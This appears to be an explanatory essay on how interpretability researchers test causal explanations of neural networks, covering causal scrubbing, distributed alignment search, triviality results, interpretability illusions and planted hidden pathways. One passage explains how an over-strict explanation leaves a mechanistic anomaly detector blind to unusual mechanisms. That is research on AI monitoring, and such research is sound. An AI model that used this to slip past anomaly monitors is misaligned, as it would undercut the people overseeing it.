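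In a stranger example, a network plays a game with an easy and a hard mode, equally common, in which it has to guess one bit that it can't compute. In easy mode a right answer earns 2 points and a wrong one loses 1, so the network guesses. In hard mode a right answer earns 10 and a wrong one loses 20, so it answers "I don't know" and gets 0. Its average is 0.25 points. We can use scrubbing to test the false hypothesis that the network knows the right answer in hard mode. When the reference input is hard, scrubbing may replace it with any input that has the same answer under the hypothesis. Half the time this is an easy input on which the network happened to guess that answer, and its guess now earns 10 points. The scrubbed average rises to about 2.6 because the hypothesis has supplied the information the network lacked. A rise this large would look suspicious on its own, but it could offset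 a drop caused by another part of the hypothesis.

Redwood proposed to fix this by letting an adversary add details to a hypothesis. If some addition changes the score a lot, the hypothesis left out something important. In the parenthesis study, the adversary could have asked for the four parts to come from the same string, which would have brought the score back down to 77 per cent. The fix fails when the adversary's graph of the network is incompatible with the original one, and Redwood had no solution for that.

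**Duplicate mechanisms.** Suppose the adder computes x + y twice and averages the copies before it adds z. An explanation that includes only one copy passes the local test if all the activations come from ordinary runs, because the two copies are then equal and the explanation gives the right total. It fails under an interchange intervention. With the base (1, 2, 3) and the source (4, 5, 6), replacing only that copy with its source value gives (9 + 3)/2 + 3 = 9, but the algorithm's output is 12.

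The local test isn't obviously wrong here. Anyone who wants to edit the network needs to know about the second copy, but someone who only wants to know how the network gets the right answer on ordinary inputs may not. Jenner says he is confused about what "important for the output" should mean in that case.

Swapping one node at a time can miss errors in an explanation. The adder with a shortcut from its input, described earlier, passed every test that swapped one node but failed one that swapped two. The comparison gives an example without a shortcut. A network checks five times whether a number lies between 5 and 10 and takes a majority vote. According to the explanation, the first two copies check only that the number is at least 5, two more check only that it is at most 10, one checks both, and the final answer is "yes" if at least four copies output yes. Swapping any one copy leaves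 the answer for the base input unchanged in both the network and the algorithm, so the explanation scores 100 per cent. But if the base is 7 and the first two copies take their values from the source 1, three yes votes remain in each. That is still a majority, so the network answers "yes", but the algorithm needs four and answers "no".

Causal scrubbing also detects this. If the inputs 1, 7 and 18 occur equally often, the scrubbed network outputs "yes" on 7 only 11 times in 16, while the original always does. Early interchange interventions swapped one variable at a time, and later versions allow several.

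### How strict should the test be?

One could accept only explanations that pass all these tests, or apply full causal abstraction to the treeified graph. Jenner doubts that this is always desirable. A stricter test makes acceptable explanations harder to find, or forces them to include more of the network, which makes them harder to understand. He also thinks there is only poor evidence that explanations that pass stricter tests hold up better on unfamiliar inputs.

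How much a small inaccuracy matters depends on the test and on what the explanation is for. Suppose a network simulates a double pendulum with 64-bit numbers and the explanation is the same calculation with 32-bit numbers. Each step is almost exactly right, so the local test gives a small error. But the motion is chaotic, so after enough steps the two simulations are in unrelated states, and the explanation is completely wrong by IIA or causal scrubbing. It will probably satisfy someone who wants to understand the method of calculation, but it won't satisfy someone who wants to predict where the pendulum ends up.

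For some purposes, a strict test can even be a drawback. In mechanistic anomaly detection, the explanation describes how the network works on normal inputs, and the detector raises an alarm when the explanation stops fitting. If the test is so strict that the explanation has to include the unusual mechanism as well, the explanation will still fit when that mechanism is active, and the detector will raise no alarm.

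## Limiting the map between network and algorithm

When a network spreads a variable over many neurons, we need an alignment map φ to swap the variable's value. Researchers usually search for φ with an optimiser, and the strength of the evidence from a passed test depends on which maps the optimiser is allowed to try.

### How distributed alignment search works

Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for φ among the rotations of a layer. The researcher chooses the layer, the algorithm and the number of rotated coordinates that each high-level variable will occupy. The search then repeats five steps:

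1. Draw a base input, choose one or more high-level variables to change, and draw a source input for each.
2. Run the algorithm on the base with those variables set to their source values. Its output is the target.
3. Run the network on all these inputs up to the chosen layer, and multiply each vector of activations by the current rotation matrix W.
4. In the base's rotated vector, replace each chosen variable's coordinates with those from its source. Rotate back, and let the remaining layers compute an output.
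5. Adjust W by gradient descent so that the network gives the target a higher probability. The network's own weights stay as they are.

For one variable with k coordinates, let A be the k rows of W that produce them. The swap then amounts to

$$h_{\text{new}} = h_{\text{base}} + A^{\top}A\,(h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}})$$

where $A^{\top}A$ projects onto the chosen subspace. The activations move towards the source inside that subspace and stay put outside it.

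In the two-neuron network for "x₁ and x₂", take the base (0, 1) and the source (1, 0). Swapping x₁ should change the output to 1, which requires the un-rotated sum to reach 2. Swapping along a direction at an angle α from the right one gives a sum of 1 + cos 2α, so the goal of the search is α = 0. Swapping the first neuron means α = 20°, which gives the 1.77 we found before. If the output were a probability that rose smoothly with the sum, gradient descent on this pair would reduce α to 0.

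After the search, the researcher fixes W and measures IIA on new pairs. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) reports that the paper introducing DAS found no alignment between the hierarchical equality algorithm and sets of neurons in a trained network, but found one after rotating a hidden layer.

### Why an unrestricted map always succeeds

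Take a network that should return x₁ and ignore x₂, where each is 0 or 1. It copies them into two hidden neurons and outputs 1 if h₁ is above 0.5. The weight on h₂ is zero. An algorithm could reach the same answer by a detour:

$$V = x_1 \oplus x_2, \qquad y = V \oplus x_2$$

Here ⊕ is "exclusive or", which gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network doesn't work this way, since x₂ has no effect on its output. The best single rotated coordinate to represent V gives the right output on 10 of the 16 pairs of base and source.

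An unrestricted map gets all 16 swaps right. Number the inputs (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) from 1 to 4, let φ send the hidden state of input n to the code (n, n), and let the first coordinate stand for V. With the base (0, 0) and the source (1, 0), the swap produces the code (3, 1). No input has that code, so we can choose which hidden state φ⁻¹ returns for it. The algorithm takes V = 1 from the source and x₂ = 0 from the base, so its output is 1, and we choose a state with h₁ above 0.5, such as (0.9, 7). If the source is (1, 1) instead, V is 0 and the output should be 0, so for the code (4, 1) we choose (0.1, 7).

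There are twelve mixed codes like these, and φ remains invertible as long as each gets its own hidden state. In the other four pairs the base and the source are the same input, so the swap changes nothing and the network gives its ordinary answer. The map φ⁻¹ is now a table of the algorithm's answers, and the network contributes only the final comparison with 0.5.

Sutter and colleagues prove that the same trick works in general, under five assumptions:

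- **Countable inputs.** We could list the possible inputs one after another, as we can with texts and digital images.
- **Input-injectivity.** Different inputs produce different activations in every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
- **Output-surjectivity.** For every layer and every possible output, some setting of that layer's activations makes the output the clear winner.
- **Enough room.** Each of the algorithm's variables can have a neuron of its own, in the right order, with at least one neuron left over in each layer.
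- **A correct network.** The network gives the same answer as the algorithm on every input.

Then some invertible map, built layer by layer, makes the algorithm an *input-restricted distributed abstraction* of the network. This is distributed abstraction as defined earlier, but with interventions limited to values that arise on other inputs, including in runs that themselves contain swaps. IIA is therefore 100 per cent for every base and every combination of sources.

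The proof uses the same idea as the example. A layer can reach only countably many states through ordinary inputs and swaps in earlier layers. There are uncountably many real numbers, so we can choose a φ for which no two of these states share a number in any coordinate. Each coordinate alone then identifies the whole state, as n did. By input-injectivity, the state identifies the input and the effect of any earlier swaps, so each coordinate determines every variable that the algorithm has computed so far. In particular, the coordinate assigned to V determines V.

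A swap then combines coordinates from different states. Since each coordinate identifies the state it came from, the combination can't be the code of any ordinary state, so φ⁻¹ is still undefined there. The leftover coordinate belongs to no variable and never changes in a swap, so it still identifies the base. Together the coordinates determine the algorithm's output, y*.

We now choose a hidden state for each mixed code. By output-surjectivity, some state makes the network output y*. Because y* scores strictly higher than every other output and the network is continuous, every state in a small region around that state also gives y*. The region contains uncountably many states and there are only countably many mixed codes, so we can assign each code a different state. We then need to define φ on the rest of the space so that it is invertible everywhere, and repeat the construction in the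 next layer.

Sutter and colleagues show that a transformer with random weights satisfies input-injectivity with probability one if we ignore rounding. Trained networks can lose information, however. The adder whose layer held only x and y + z had lost some, so no map could recover x + y from that layer. Output-surjectivity can fail when a small layer feeds a very large vocabulary, although language models seem able to produce nearly every token in practice. The last assumption, that the network's own answers are right, is unavoidable. If the base and the source are the same input, φ⁻¹ undoes φ exactly, so the intervention leaves the network's answer unchanged, and that answer has to be right.

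### Experiments with more flexible maps

A map that exists may still be impossible to find by training, so Sutter and colleagues ran DAS with three kinds of map. One leaves the neurons as they are and searches for the best sets of them. Another is the usual rotation. The most flexible is a reversible network, or RevNet. A layer of a RevNet splits its input into two halves, u and v, and computes

$$u' = u + F(v), \qquad v' = v + G(u')$$

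where F and G are small ordinary networks. We can undo each step by subtraction, however complicated F and G are. Adding layers, or making F and G wider, produces more complex maps.

The first task was hierarchical equality, with each object given as a list of four numbers between −0.5 and 0.5. The network had three hidden layers of 16 neurons and was over 99 per cent accurate. Each search used 1,280,000 interventions, and its result was tested on another 10,000. With rotations, IIA for the algorithm that computes both equalities fell substantially in the third layer. With a ten-layer RevNet, it was close to perfect in every layer. Someone using only rotations might conclude that the third layer no longer encodes the two truth values, whereas someone using a RevNet would find them in all three.

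Before the network was trained, the most complex maps gave an IIA of over 80 per cent in the first layer, on a task where guessing gives about 50 per cent. As training went on, simpler maps gradually reached high scores too.

One algorithm's IIA, however, stayed around 50 per cent under every kind of map. This algorithm stores the first object itself and then computes the answer in a single step. The hidden states probably contained the necessary information, since no two of 1,280,000 random inputs produced the same hidden state. A RevNet trained on only 1,000 examples reached over 99 per cent on those examples, but with the full set it did not exceed 55 per cent even on its training data. Sutter and colleagues therefore conclude that the RevNet was too small for the map that the theorem requires.

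A third set of experiments is especially informative because the researchers knew which algorithm each network used. Let P, Q and R be three equalities between pairs of objects. One algorithm computes "(P and Q) or (Q and R)", and another gets the same answer by computing "Q and (P or R)". Sutter and colleagues trained one network to hold the first algorithm's intermediate values in fixed neurons, trained another to do the same for the second, and tested both algorithms on each network.

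| Version the network was trained to use | IIA for that version, with a rotation | IIA for the other version, with a rotation | With a RevNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| (P and Q) or (Q and R) | about 100% | about 75% | almost no difference between the two |
| Q and (P or R) | about 100% | about 65% | about 100% for both |

Rotations picked out the right algorithm, which RevNets could not do. But the comparison favours rotations, because training had put the variables in separate neurons, where a rotation was certain to find them.

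The last experiments used language models from the Pythia family, with 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. The task was indirect object identification. Given a text such as "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to", the model should continue with "Juana". The algorithm records in one intermediate variable whether the giver is the first or the second person named, then outputs the other name. Only the two larger models learn the task, but RevNet maps reached 100 per cent IIA in untrained models of all four sizes. IIA was lower in the two small models after full training, possibly because the activations of such models concentrate in a few directions late in training.

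In the largest model, accuracy began to rise around training step 3,000. An eight-layer RevNet gave nearly perfect IIA throughout training, starting from random weights. One- and two-layer RevNets reached perfect IIA only as training proceeded. IIA with rotations rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy and came close to perfect only in the fully trained model.

The theorem doesn't cover the untrained models, because they don't solve the task. They could not have scored 100 per cent if the test had paired every text with itself as well as with others. But a random sample of pairs contains few texts paired with themselves, if any, and the map can supply the right answers for all the other pairs.

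### Does everything implement every computation?

Philosophers faced this problem decades before anyone applied causal abstraction to neural networks. In the 1960s Hilary Putnam proposed that a physical system implements a computation if its states map onto the states of a computational model so that the system's transitions follow the model's. Putnam (1988) and John Searle (1992) later argued that a condition like this is far too easy to meet. Suppose a rock passes through physical states r₁, r₂ and r₃, and a computational model goes from A to B and back to A. If we map r₁ and r₃ to A and r₂ to B, the rock meets Putnam's condition for implementing the model.

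David Chalmers replied that computational states have parts. In his account, each part must correspond to a part of the physical system, and the causal relations among the physical parts must match those in the computation, even for states that never occur. The rock fails this requirement because r₁, r₂ and r₃ do not determine what it would do if one part of its state were different.

Geiger, Harding and Icard use causal abstraction to make this kind of requirement precise. They call a one-to-one change of variables a *translation*. Under the slogan "No Computation without Abstraction", they argue that a system implements an algorithm only if the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of some translation of the system. But since any translation is allowed, the theorem of Sutter and colleagues applies too, and Geiger and colleagues accept that it is a stronger triviality argument than the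 older ones. Requiring separate parts and counterfactuals does not exclude the unwanted cases, because φ constructs both.

Their own example is a circuit for hierarchical equality with four inputs, each 0 or 1. In the usual algorithm, B₁ records whether the first two inputs match, B₂ records whether the last two match, and the output records whether B₁ equals B₂. The circuit instead has one unit, D₂, that computes the final answer from all four inputs, and the output copies D₂. Another unit, D₁, computes B₁, but no other unit uses it. Still, B₂ is 1 exactly when D₁ equals D₂, so recoding (D₁, D₂) as (B₁, B₂) turns the circuit into the algorithm. Setting B₁ to 1 then means holding D₁ at 1 and replacing D₂'s mechanism with one that compares only the last two inputs.

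Geiger and colleagues acknowledge that most people would say this circuit doesn't use the algorithm, but they are inclined to count meeting their requirement as sufficient for implementation, not just necessary. On the interventionist view, we should be able to use an explanation to change and control a system, and the translation lets us do that. The re-coded interventions also behave like ordinary ones, in that we can change one variable and leave the others alone. They suggest the theorem may even be good news, because it guarantees a way to use concepts such as "same shape" to control any network that solves a task.

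This fairly describes what the map makes possible, but the control can come from the map rather than from anything the network does. In the network that returns x₁, we could set V only because we had written the algorithm's answers into φ⁻¹, and we could have done the same for any other algorithm with the same outputs. Geiger and colleagues also point out that the required interventions may be too complex to find or carry out. That was true of the algorithm that stores the first object, but RevNets succeeded with the others.

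### Linear maps and what they miss

The most common response is to allow only linear maps, such as rotations. This fits the *linear representation hypothesis* that networks encode information in linear subspaces of their activations. One argument for the hypothesis is that each neuron begins by taking a weighted sum of its inputs, so later layers can easily read anything a weighted sum can extract. The results in the table also support the restriction, as does the fact that rotations tracked accuracy in the largest Pythia model.

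The hypothesis then becomes an assumption of the test. Geiger and colleagues list studies that used linear maps to find variables for arithmetic, sentiment, factual recall, syntax and several other tasks. They remark that all of these studies rest on the tacit assumption that a linear map can find any causal structure that exists. The successes are evidence that networks store some variables linearly. A failure could mean that the network lacks the variable or stores it non-linearly.

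Suppose a network stores a two-letter word in a single number. The first letter contributes 10 for A and −10 for B, and the second contributes 1 for A and −1 for B. AB is then 9, BA is −9 and BB is −11. To change the first letter of AB to B, we need to get from 9 to −11. Swapping in the number for BA gives −9, which changes the second letter too, because both letters lie along the same direction and a rotation can't separate them. A non-linear map can separate them by taking the sign as the first letter and what remains after subtracting that letter's contribution as the second. Róbert Csordás and colleagues found a code of this kind in 2024 in small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences. The direction of a vector stored the symbol, and the vector's length stored the symbol's position.

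It is less clear whether other examples are non-linear. Language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which Sutter and colleagues count as non-linear. But the circle lies in a plane, and DAS can swap a plane if we allow it two coordinates, so Geiger and colleagues describe such features as linear but multi-dimensional. A model trained on the board game Othello at first seemed to represent the board non-linearly, but later work found a linear representation. As of 2025, Geiger and colleagues knew of no causal variable that a pretrained large language model stores non-linearly. This is fairly weak evidence in favor of linear maps, because most of the searches could only have found variables stored linearly.

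Linear maps can also have the original problem. Sutter and colleagues found that a rotation sometimes scores higher than the network's own accuracy, so it may be doing part of the task. A rotation can also pick out a direction that the network doesn't normally use. Rotations can be flexible, because choosing a k-dimensional subspace in a layer of d neurons involves k(d − k) adjustable numbers. For a layer of 1,000 neurons, that is 999 for a single direction but 250,000 if the variable gets half the coordinates, as it did in the Pythia experiments.

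In *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, Muratore and Mathis (2026) therefore use a low-rank projection. Their swap has the same formula as in DAS, but A has far fewer rows than the layer has neurons. They keep the map linear because, they argue, a successful abstraction establishes less when the map is non-linear.

They also change where the targets come from. The researcher writes a list of possible answers for each prompt and a rule for how a swap should change the answer, instead of a full algorithm. Suppose the variable is the position of the correct option in a multiple-choice question, and the base question labels its options X, C, P and A. If the model gives C a probability of 0.70 and each of the others 0.05, the listed answers have a total probability of 0.85, and 82 per cent of that is on the second position. If the model chooses the fourth option on the source question, the swap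 should make it answer A on the base question, whatever labels the source question used. The targets come from the model's own answers, including its wrong ones, so a map doesn't score better for making an incompetent network solve the task.

On a standard benchmark for locating causal variables, Muratore and Mathis report results comparable to those of supervised alignment with the same amount of data and training. When they also trained the subspace for steering, steering with it produced the requested answer in 94.8 per cent of held-out cases, without a source prompt. These results show that a tight restriction needn't reduce accuracy much on such tasks. But the rule doesn't constrain intermediate steps, so a success locates a variable but doesn't establish the algorithm that uses it. A low-rank projection will also miss any variable that needs more dimensions than the researcher allows.

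### Weighing accuracy against complexity

We could allow non-linear maps but penalise their complexity. On this view, 100 per cent IIA with an eight-layer RevNet is poor evidence that the network implements the algorithm, since the same kind of map also scores 100 per cent on a network with random weights. A high score is much better evidence if the map is simple and scores poorly on random weights.

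Researchers had the same debate about probes, because a powerful enough probe can learn a task that the network itself doesn't perform. They proposed measuring how well a probe memorises arbitrary labels, plotting its accuracy against its complexity, and counting the bits needed to describe the probe and its errors. Sutter and colleagues say that none of these settled the debate. Researchers don't agree on how to measure complexity or how much extra accuracy justifies more of it. If a rotation scores 90 per cent and a one-layer RevNet scores 98, researchers can agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether the variable is linear.

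Sutter and colleagues call this the *non-linear representation dilemma*. Their results on the largest Pythia model inclined them towards the linear hypothesis, because the fit of rotations tracked the model's performance while complex maps fit perfectly throughout, but they admit they cannot turn this intuition into a formal argument. A penalty for complexity also favours simpler maps, which may be wrong for a particular network. In the two-letter example, the simplest map that works is non-linear, and a heavy enough penalty would reject it.

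Comparing the trained network with one that has random weights avoids some of these problems, because it needs no measure of complexity. But the comparison shows only that training made the variable easier to find with a given kind of map, not that the network uses the variable.

### Testing the map on new inputs

The map in the proof is an extreme case of overfitting, because it needs a separate entry for every combination of inputs. We would therefore expect a map learned from examples to fail on inputs it hasn't seen, unless the network organises its activations as the algorithm requires.

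The results depend on whether the test data contains new names as well as new texts. In the main experiments on indirect object identification, the training and test data shared names but no texts, and untrained models scored 100 per cent. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for the test, they found no map that worked for the untrained model with 410 million parameters. In the trained model, the RevNet map was still perfect and the rotation scored reasonably well.

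This is the clearest separation between trained and untrained networks in their work, but new inputs don't always expose a bad map. In hierarchical equality, the inputs are random lists of real numbers, so practically every test object is new, yet maps for untrained networks still scored over 80 per cent. A RevNet can learn to compare lists of numbers in general, so the comparison also works on new lists. Since the theorem covers every input, the requirement can limit only which map a particular search finds, not which maps exist.

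Geiger and colleagues care about new inputs for a different reason. They argue that we usually want an explanation so that we can predict what a system will do in cases we haven't observed. Suppose a child sees two shapes and two faces, and can tell whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both match or neither does. If she really uses the two-step algorithm, she should manage with arrows in place of faces, provided she can tell up from down. If she can tell up from down but still fails, her internal state represents sameness only in some narrower domain. They cite a 2025 study by Jing Huang and colleagues in which variables located with linear maps helped predict whether language models would answer correctly on unfamiliar versions of a task, such as comparing prices in Turkish lira.

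This requirement means that a claim must specify which inputs the algorithm is supposed to cover. A network might use an algorithm for names that are common in its training data and do something else for rare ones. The claim about common names would then be true, but a test on rare names would wrongly reject it.

### Maps that follow the network's own use of information

A more direct approach would be to accept a map only if it fits how the network uses information. Geiger and colleagues suggest that an algorithm predicts new behaviour well if the network encodes its variables in "vehicles native to how the system works". The network then has some chance of giving the right variable the right value on an unfamiliar input, while there is little reason to expect this with a contrived re-coding. They regard this as a possible motivation for linear maps, and add that the right restriction may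 differ between brains and artificial networks.

"Native" is hard to turn into a test. Geiger and colleagues list three conditions for saying that part of a system represents something: the part carries information about that thing, the system uses the information, and the representation could be wrong. Their circuit meets all three for B₁ under the re-coding, even though D₁, the unit that computes B₁, feeds into nothing. They conclude that we also need to know how the system learns, so the answer depends on the system's history as well as its present wiring.

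Allowing only native maps also risks circularity. We need to know how the network encodes information to decide which maps are native, and DAS is one of the main ways of finding out. Sutter and colleagues ask what we can learn about encoding from such tests if we have to assume an answer to run them.

But some evidence doesn't depend on the choice of φ. In the network that returns x₁, the zero weight on h₂ shows that x₂ can't affect the output in normal operation. Sutter and colleagues measured the distances between activations in the network trained on hierarchical equality. In the third layer, the closest inputs that differed in at least one of the two truth values were about 45 times as far apart as the closest inputs that agreed on both. At the input, the ratio was about 2. The network had pulled together the inputs that the two-equality algorithm treats alike, which is some reason to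 prefer this algorithm to the one that stores the first object.

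## Checking that a passed test has found the right cause

Testing a simple map on new inputs rules out many false alignments, but a claim can still pass every swap and identify the wrong variable. This can happen when two inputs always vary together, when the swap activates a pathway that the network doesn't normally use, or when the map connects two directions that are separate in the network.

### Two inputs that always agree

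A post on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers write, gives a very small example. *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability* describes a network with two inputs, X₁ and X₂, each 0 or 1. We can write it as

$$X_3 = X_1, \qquad X_4 = X_2, \qquad X_5 = X_3$$

where X₅ is the output. X₁ determines the output and X₂ has no effect on it. Suppose that the only possible inputs are (0, 0) and (1, 1). The high-level model is a chain, Y₁ → Y₂ → Y₃, in which each variable copies the one before. The abstraction map takes Y₁ from X₂, Y₂ from X₃ and Y₃ from X₅, so it credits the output to the wrong input.

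This claim passes the test. On the input (0, 0), setting Y₂ to 1 in the high-level model gives (0, 1, 1). Setting X₃ to 1 in the network gives (0, 0, 1, 0, 1), which the map also turns into (0, 1, 1). The two models also agree on the other input and the other setting, and on ordinary runs. They disagree only on inputs such as (1, 0), where the high-level model predicts 0 and the network outputs 1. The adder had the same problem when every test input was a run of consecutive digits.

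One commenter replied that no finite set of inputs is enough. Given any network and any high-level model that abstracts it, we can build a second network that behaves identically on all the inputs tested so far and differently on the next one. The post's author agreed, but said the puzzle was that causal abstraction is supposed to describe the mechanism, and here it describes the mechanism wrongly even on (0, 0) and (1, 1).

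Another commenter wanted to allow explanations that hold only for some inputs, since trained networks often use mechanisms that work on typical inputs and fail on contrived ones. Such an explanation should state its condition, here x₁ = x₂. The author replied that adding the condition would make the predictions correct but not make the model a good explanation of what happens on those inputs.

Both replies are reasonable, and they are about different claims. When x₁ = x₂, "take Y₁ from X₁" and "take Y₁ from X₂" are the same function, so the formal claim is no more about X₂ than about X₁. It is the claim that the value shared by both inputs reaches the output through X₃, which is true. "X₂ causes the output" also implies that changing X₂ alone would change the output. This is false, but the only experiment that would show it is to change X₂ alone, which the condition x₁ = x₂ rules out.

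Causal scrubbing would catch the error if the hypothesis represents the two inputs as separate nodes. If the hypothesis leaves out X₁, the experimenter can take X₁ from a random input and X₂ from a matching one. X₃ then receives a random value and performance drops. The test works because it feeds the network a combination, such as (1, 0), that the input range doesn't contain. A researcher who stays inside the range has to read the weights instead, or accept that the data can't separate the two inputs.

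### Dormant pathways

Swaps can also create an effect that the network never had. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, call this an interpretability illusion. Their toy network receives a number x and has three hidden units:

$$h_1 = x, \qquad h_2 = 0, \qquad h_3 = x, \qquad y = 2h_2 + h_3$$

The output is x, and only h₃ carries the signal to it. The first unit varies with the input but has no weight to the output, so it is called *causally disconnected*. The second would affect the output but is always 0, so it is called *dormant*.

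Take x = 1 as the base and x = 5 as the source. Swapping different parts of the hidden layer has these results:

| What we copy from the source | Hidden units afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| h₁ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₂ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₁ and h₂ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| The direction halfway between h₁ and h₂ | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| h₃ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |

In the fourth row, we copy the coordinate along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2. It is 5/√2 for the source and 1/√2 for the base. Moving the base along v by the difference adds 2 to both h₁ and h₂. Since h₂ has a weight of 2, this adds 4 to the output. The same calculation gives the source's x for every pair of inputs, so the claim that v carries x has an IIA of 100 per cent. But h₂ is 2 only because we used the variation in h₁ to change it.

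Makelov and colleagues looked for this in GPT-2 Small, an early language model from OpenAI, on the indirect object identification task. Earlier work had found that heads in layers 7 and 8 send later heads a signal about the position of the repeated name. The MLP in layer 8 lies between them and seemed to contribute very little. The researchers used DAS to find one direction for the signal in this MLP's activations and another in the residual stream. They measured how much the model's average preference for the right name over the repeated one fell, with 100 per cent meaning that no average preference remained.

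| What they copied | Fall in preference | Swaps that changed the answer |
|---|---|---|
| All of the MLP's activations | −8% | 0.0% |
| The DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Only the part of it that the MLP's output weights read | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| The DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

Copying everything in the MLP slightly strengthened the right answer, but copying one direction inside it removed almost half the preference. MLPs have many directions that make this possible. This one, in GPT-2 Small, has 3,072 neurons and writes to a stream of 768 numbers, so at least three quarters of the dimensions in its activations have no effect on what it writes. These directions form the *null space* of the output weights.

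The MLP direction changed the answer in only 4.2 per cent of swaps, so anyone who scored it by that measure alone would have rejected it. Makelov and colleagues prefer the graded measure because several components usually contribute to one signal, and three components with an effect this large would together change the answer.

### Is the illusion really an illusion?

Makelov and colleagues point out in a footnote that the toy network can be described in another way. We can rotate its hidden layer so that v becomes one of the axes. The other two axes can then point along (1, −1, 2), which varies with x but doesn't affect the output, and (−1, 1, 1), which affects the output but is always 0. In these coordinates, v carries the signal and h₃ is the mixture of a disconnected and a dormant direction. We can't tell from the network's behaviour which description is right.

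A real transformer allows less freedom in choosing coordinates. The units h₁ and h₂ correspond to the MLP, and h₃ corresponds to the residual stream that passes around it. A rotation of all three would mix the activations of different components, so it would not be a change of coordinates inside one layer. The case against the MLP direction is therefore stronger than the case against v in the toy example.

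Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that intuitive and desirable explanations can also count as illusions under the technical definition. They attribute the cases found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions.

Part of their objection is that a faithful representation can lie partly in the null space. For example, suppose a component stores x as the pair (x, x/10), and the next layer ignores the first number and multiplies the second by ten. The component stores x along the direction (1, 1/10), but 99 per cent of that direction's squared length lies in the first number. Copying along this direction works because it also copies the second number, which carries x to the next layer. A large null-space part is therefore not by itself evidence of an illusion. The test is whether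 the remaining part works alone. It does in this example, but in GPT-2's MLP it kept less than a third of the effect.

The two sides still disagree about how to describe a component whose effects cancel. In the toy, replace h₁ and h₂ by coordinates along (1, 1) and (1, −1). One then contributes x to the output and the other contributes −x, so both directions carry the variable and a swap along one of them disrupts a real cancellation. Makelov and colleagues accept that this description is mathematically equivalent but find it implausible for trained networks, because every MLP between two communicating components would then probably contain such a pair. That is a judgement about what training is likely to produce, which neither the swap nor the algebra can settle. Atticus Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the conference version of the original paper, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024).

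### Activations that the network never produces

In the toy example, the swap set h₂ to 2, although h₂ is 0 on every input. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that interventions often produce activations outside the network's normal range.

Swapping neurons one at a time can push activations outside their normal range even when both inputs are ordinary. Suppose the activations for one class of inputs fill a disc of radius r around the origin. If we take the first coordinate from (r, 0) and the second from (0, r), we get (r, r), which lies outside the disc, 1.41r from the centre. Grant and colleagues prove that some swap leaves the normal range for practically every shape except a box whose sides are parallel to the axes. They also tested three common methods (adding the difference between two class averages,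 replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and a version of DAS), and all three shifted the distribution of activations by more than natural samples differed from each other.

Such divergence can be harmless. The unusual part can't affect anything later if the next layer doesn't use it. A swap that changes a number from 2 to 5 is also harmless if later layers use only the number's sign. The combination with the other activations may be new, but it has the same effect as the old one. Whether this is acceptable depends on the claim, because a change with no effect on the final output can still change an intermediate layer that someone is trying to explain.

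In the harmful cases, the unusual activations recruit a *hidden pathway*, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs. Grant and colleagues give an example with four activations, a to d, and three later units:

$$u_1 = \text{ReLU}(0.75a + 0.25b + 0.5d - 0.5)$$
$$u_2 = \text{ReLU}(b - 0.5), \qquad u_3 = \text{ReLU}(a + b - c - d)$$

The network answers A if the three units have a positive sum, and B otherwise. Inputs of class A produce (1, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 1, 1, 0), and inputs of class B produce (0, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 0, 1, 1). The unit u₃ is 0 for all four.

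We turn B into A by adding the difference between the class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). The first B vector becomes (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), for which u₁ and u₂ are 0 and u₃ is 0.5. The answer changes to A, but only because of u₃, which no natural input activates. The second B vector becomes (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) and also gives A, but through u₁, which the network uses for class A. An experimenter who counts changed answers would record both as successes.

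Grant and colleagues suggest moving each changed vector to the nearest mixture of natural class-A vectors. A success that disappears after the move counts as dependent on the divergence. In this example, both vectors move to (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), where all three units are 0 and the network answers B. The check therefore also rejects the second success, which used a normal unit. It is too strict here because a mixture of two natural vectors need not be natural itself, and this network doesn't answer A at the average of its class-A vectors.

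A hidden pathway can also go unnoticed until the context changes. Grant and colleagues extend the example with a third answer, C, and an extra signal from the context. When the signal is weak, the first changed vector still gives A, so a researcher who tested only weak signals would see nothing wrong. When the signal is 0.9, the same vector gives C, although no natural vector would do so at that level.

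To reduce this divergence, Grant and colleagues add a penalty while training DAS that pulls each changed activation towards the average of natural activations with the intended values of the high-level variables. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty reduced the divergence without lowering IIA. In a synthetic task, divergence along the relevant dimensions fell from 0.032 to 0.007 while IIA stayed above 99 per cent, and the resulting maps worked better on classes outside their training data. Grant and colleagues stress that a smaller divergence makes hidden pathways less likely but doesn't exclude them, and that they have no general way to tell harmful divergence from harmless.

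*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) tested possible ways to check that a passed test has found the right cause, by planting hidden pathways in four pretrained language models with up to 7 billion parameters. Each planted unit has a threshold slightly above anything the test prompts produce, so it stays inactive and the model's answers don't change. Liu and Chen then switched the planted units off after a successful intervention to see whether the answer changed back, which would show that the intervention had relied on them.

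Distance from natural activations was a poor guide to which successes were genuine. Liu and Chen score each detector by how often it ranks a randomly chosen false success, produced through a planted pathway, as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine one, so guessing scores 0.5. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", the distance to the nearest natural activation scored between 0.21 and 0.46, so the false successes tended to be closer to natural activations than the genuine ones. A small move in the wrong direction can be enough to activate a later unit.

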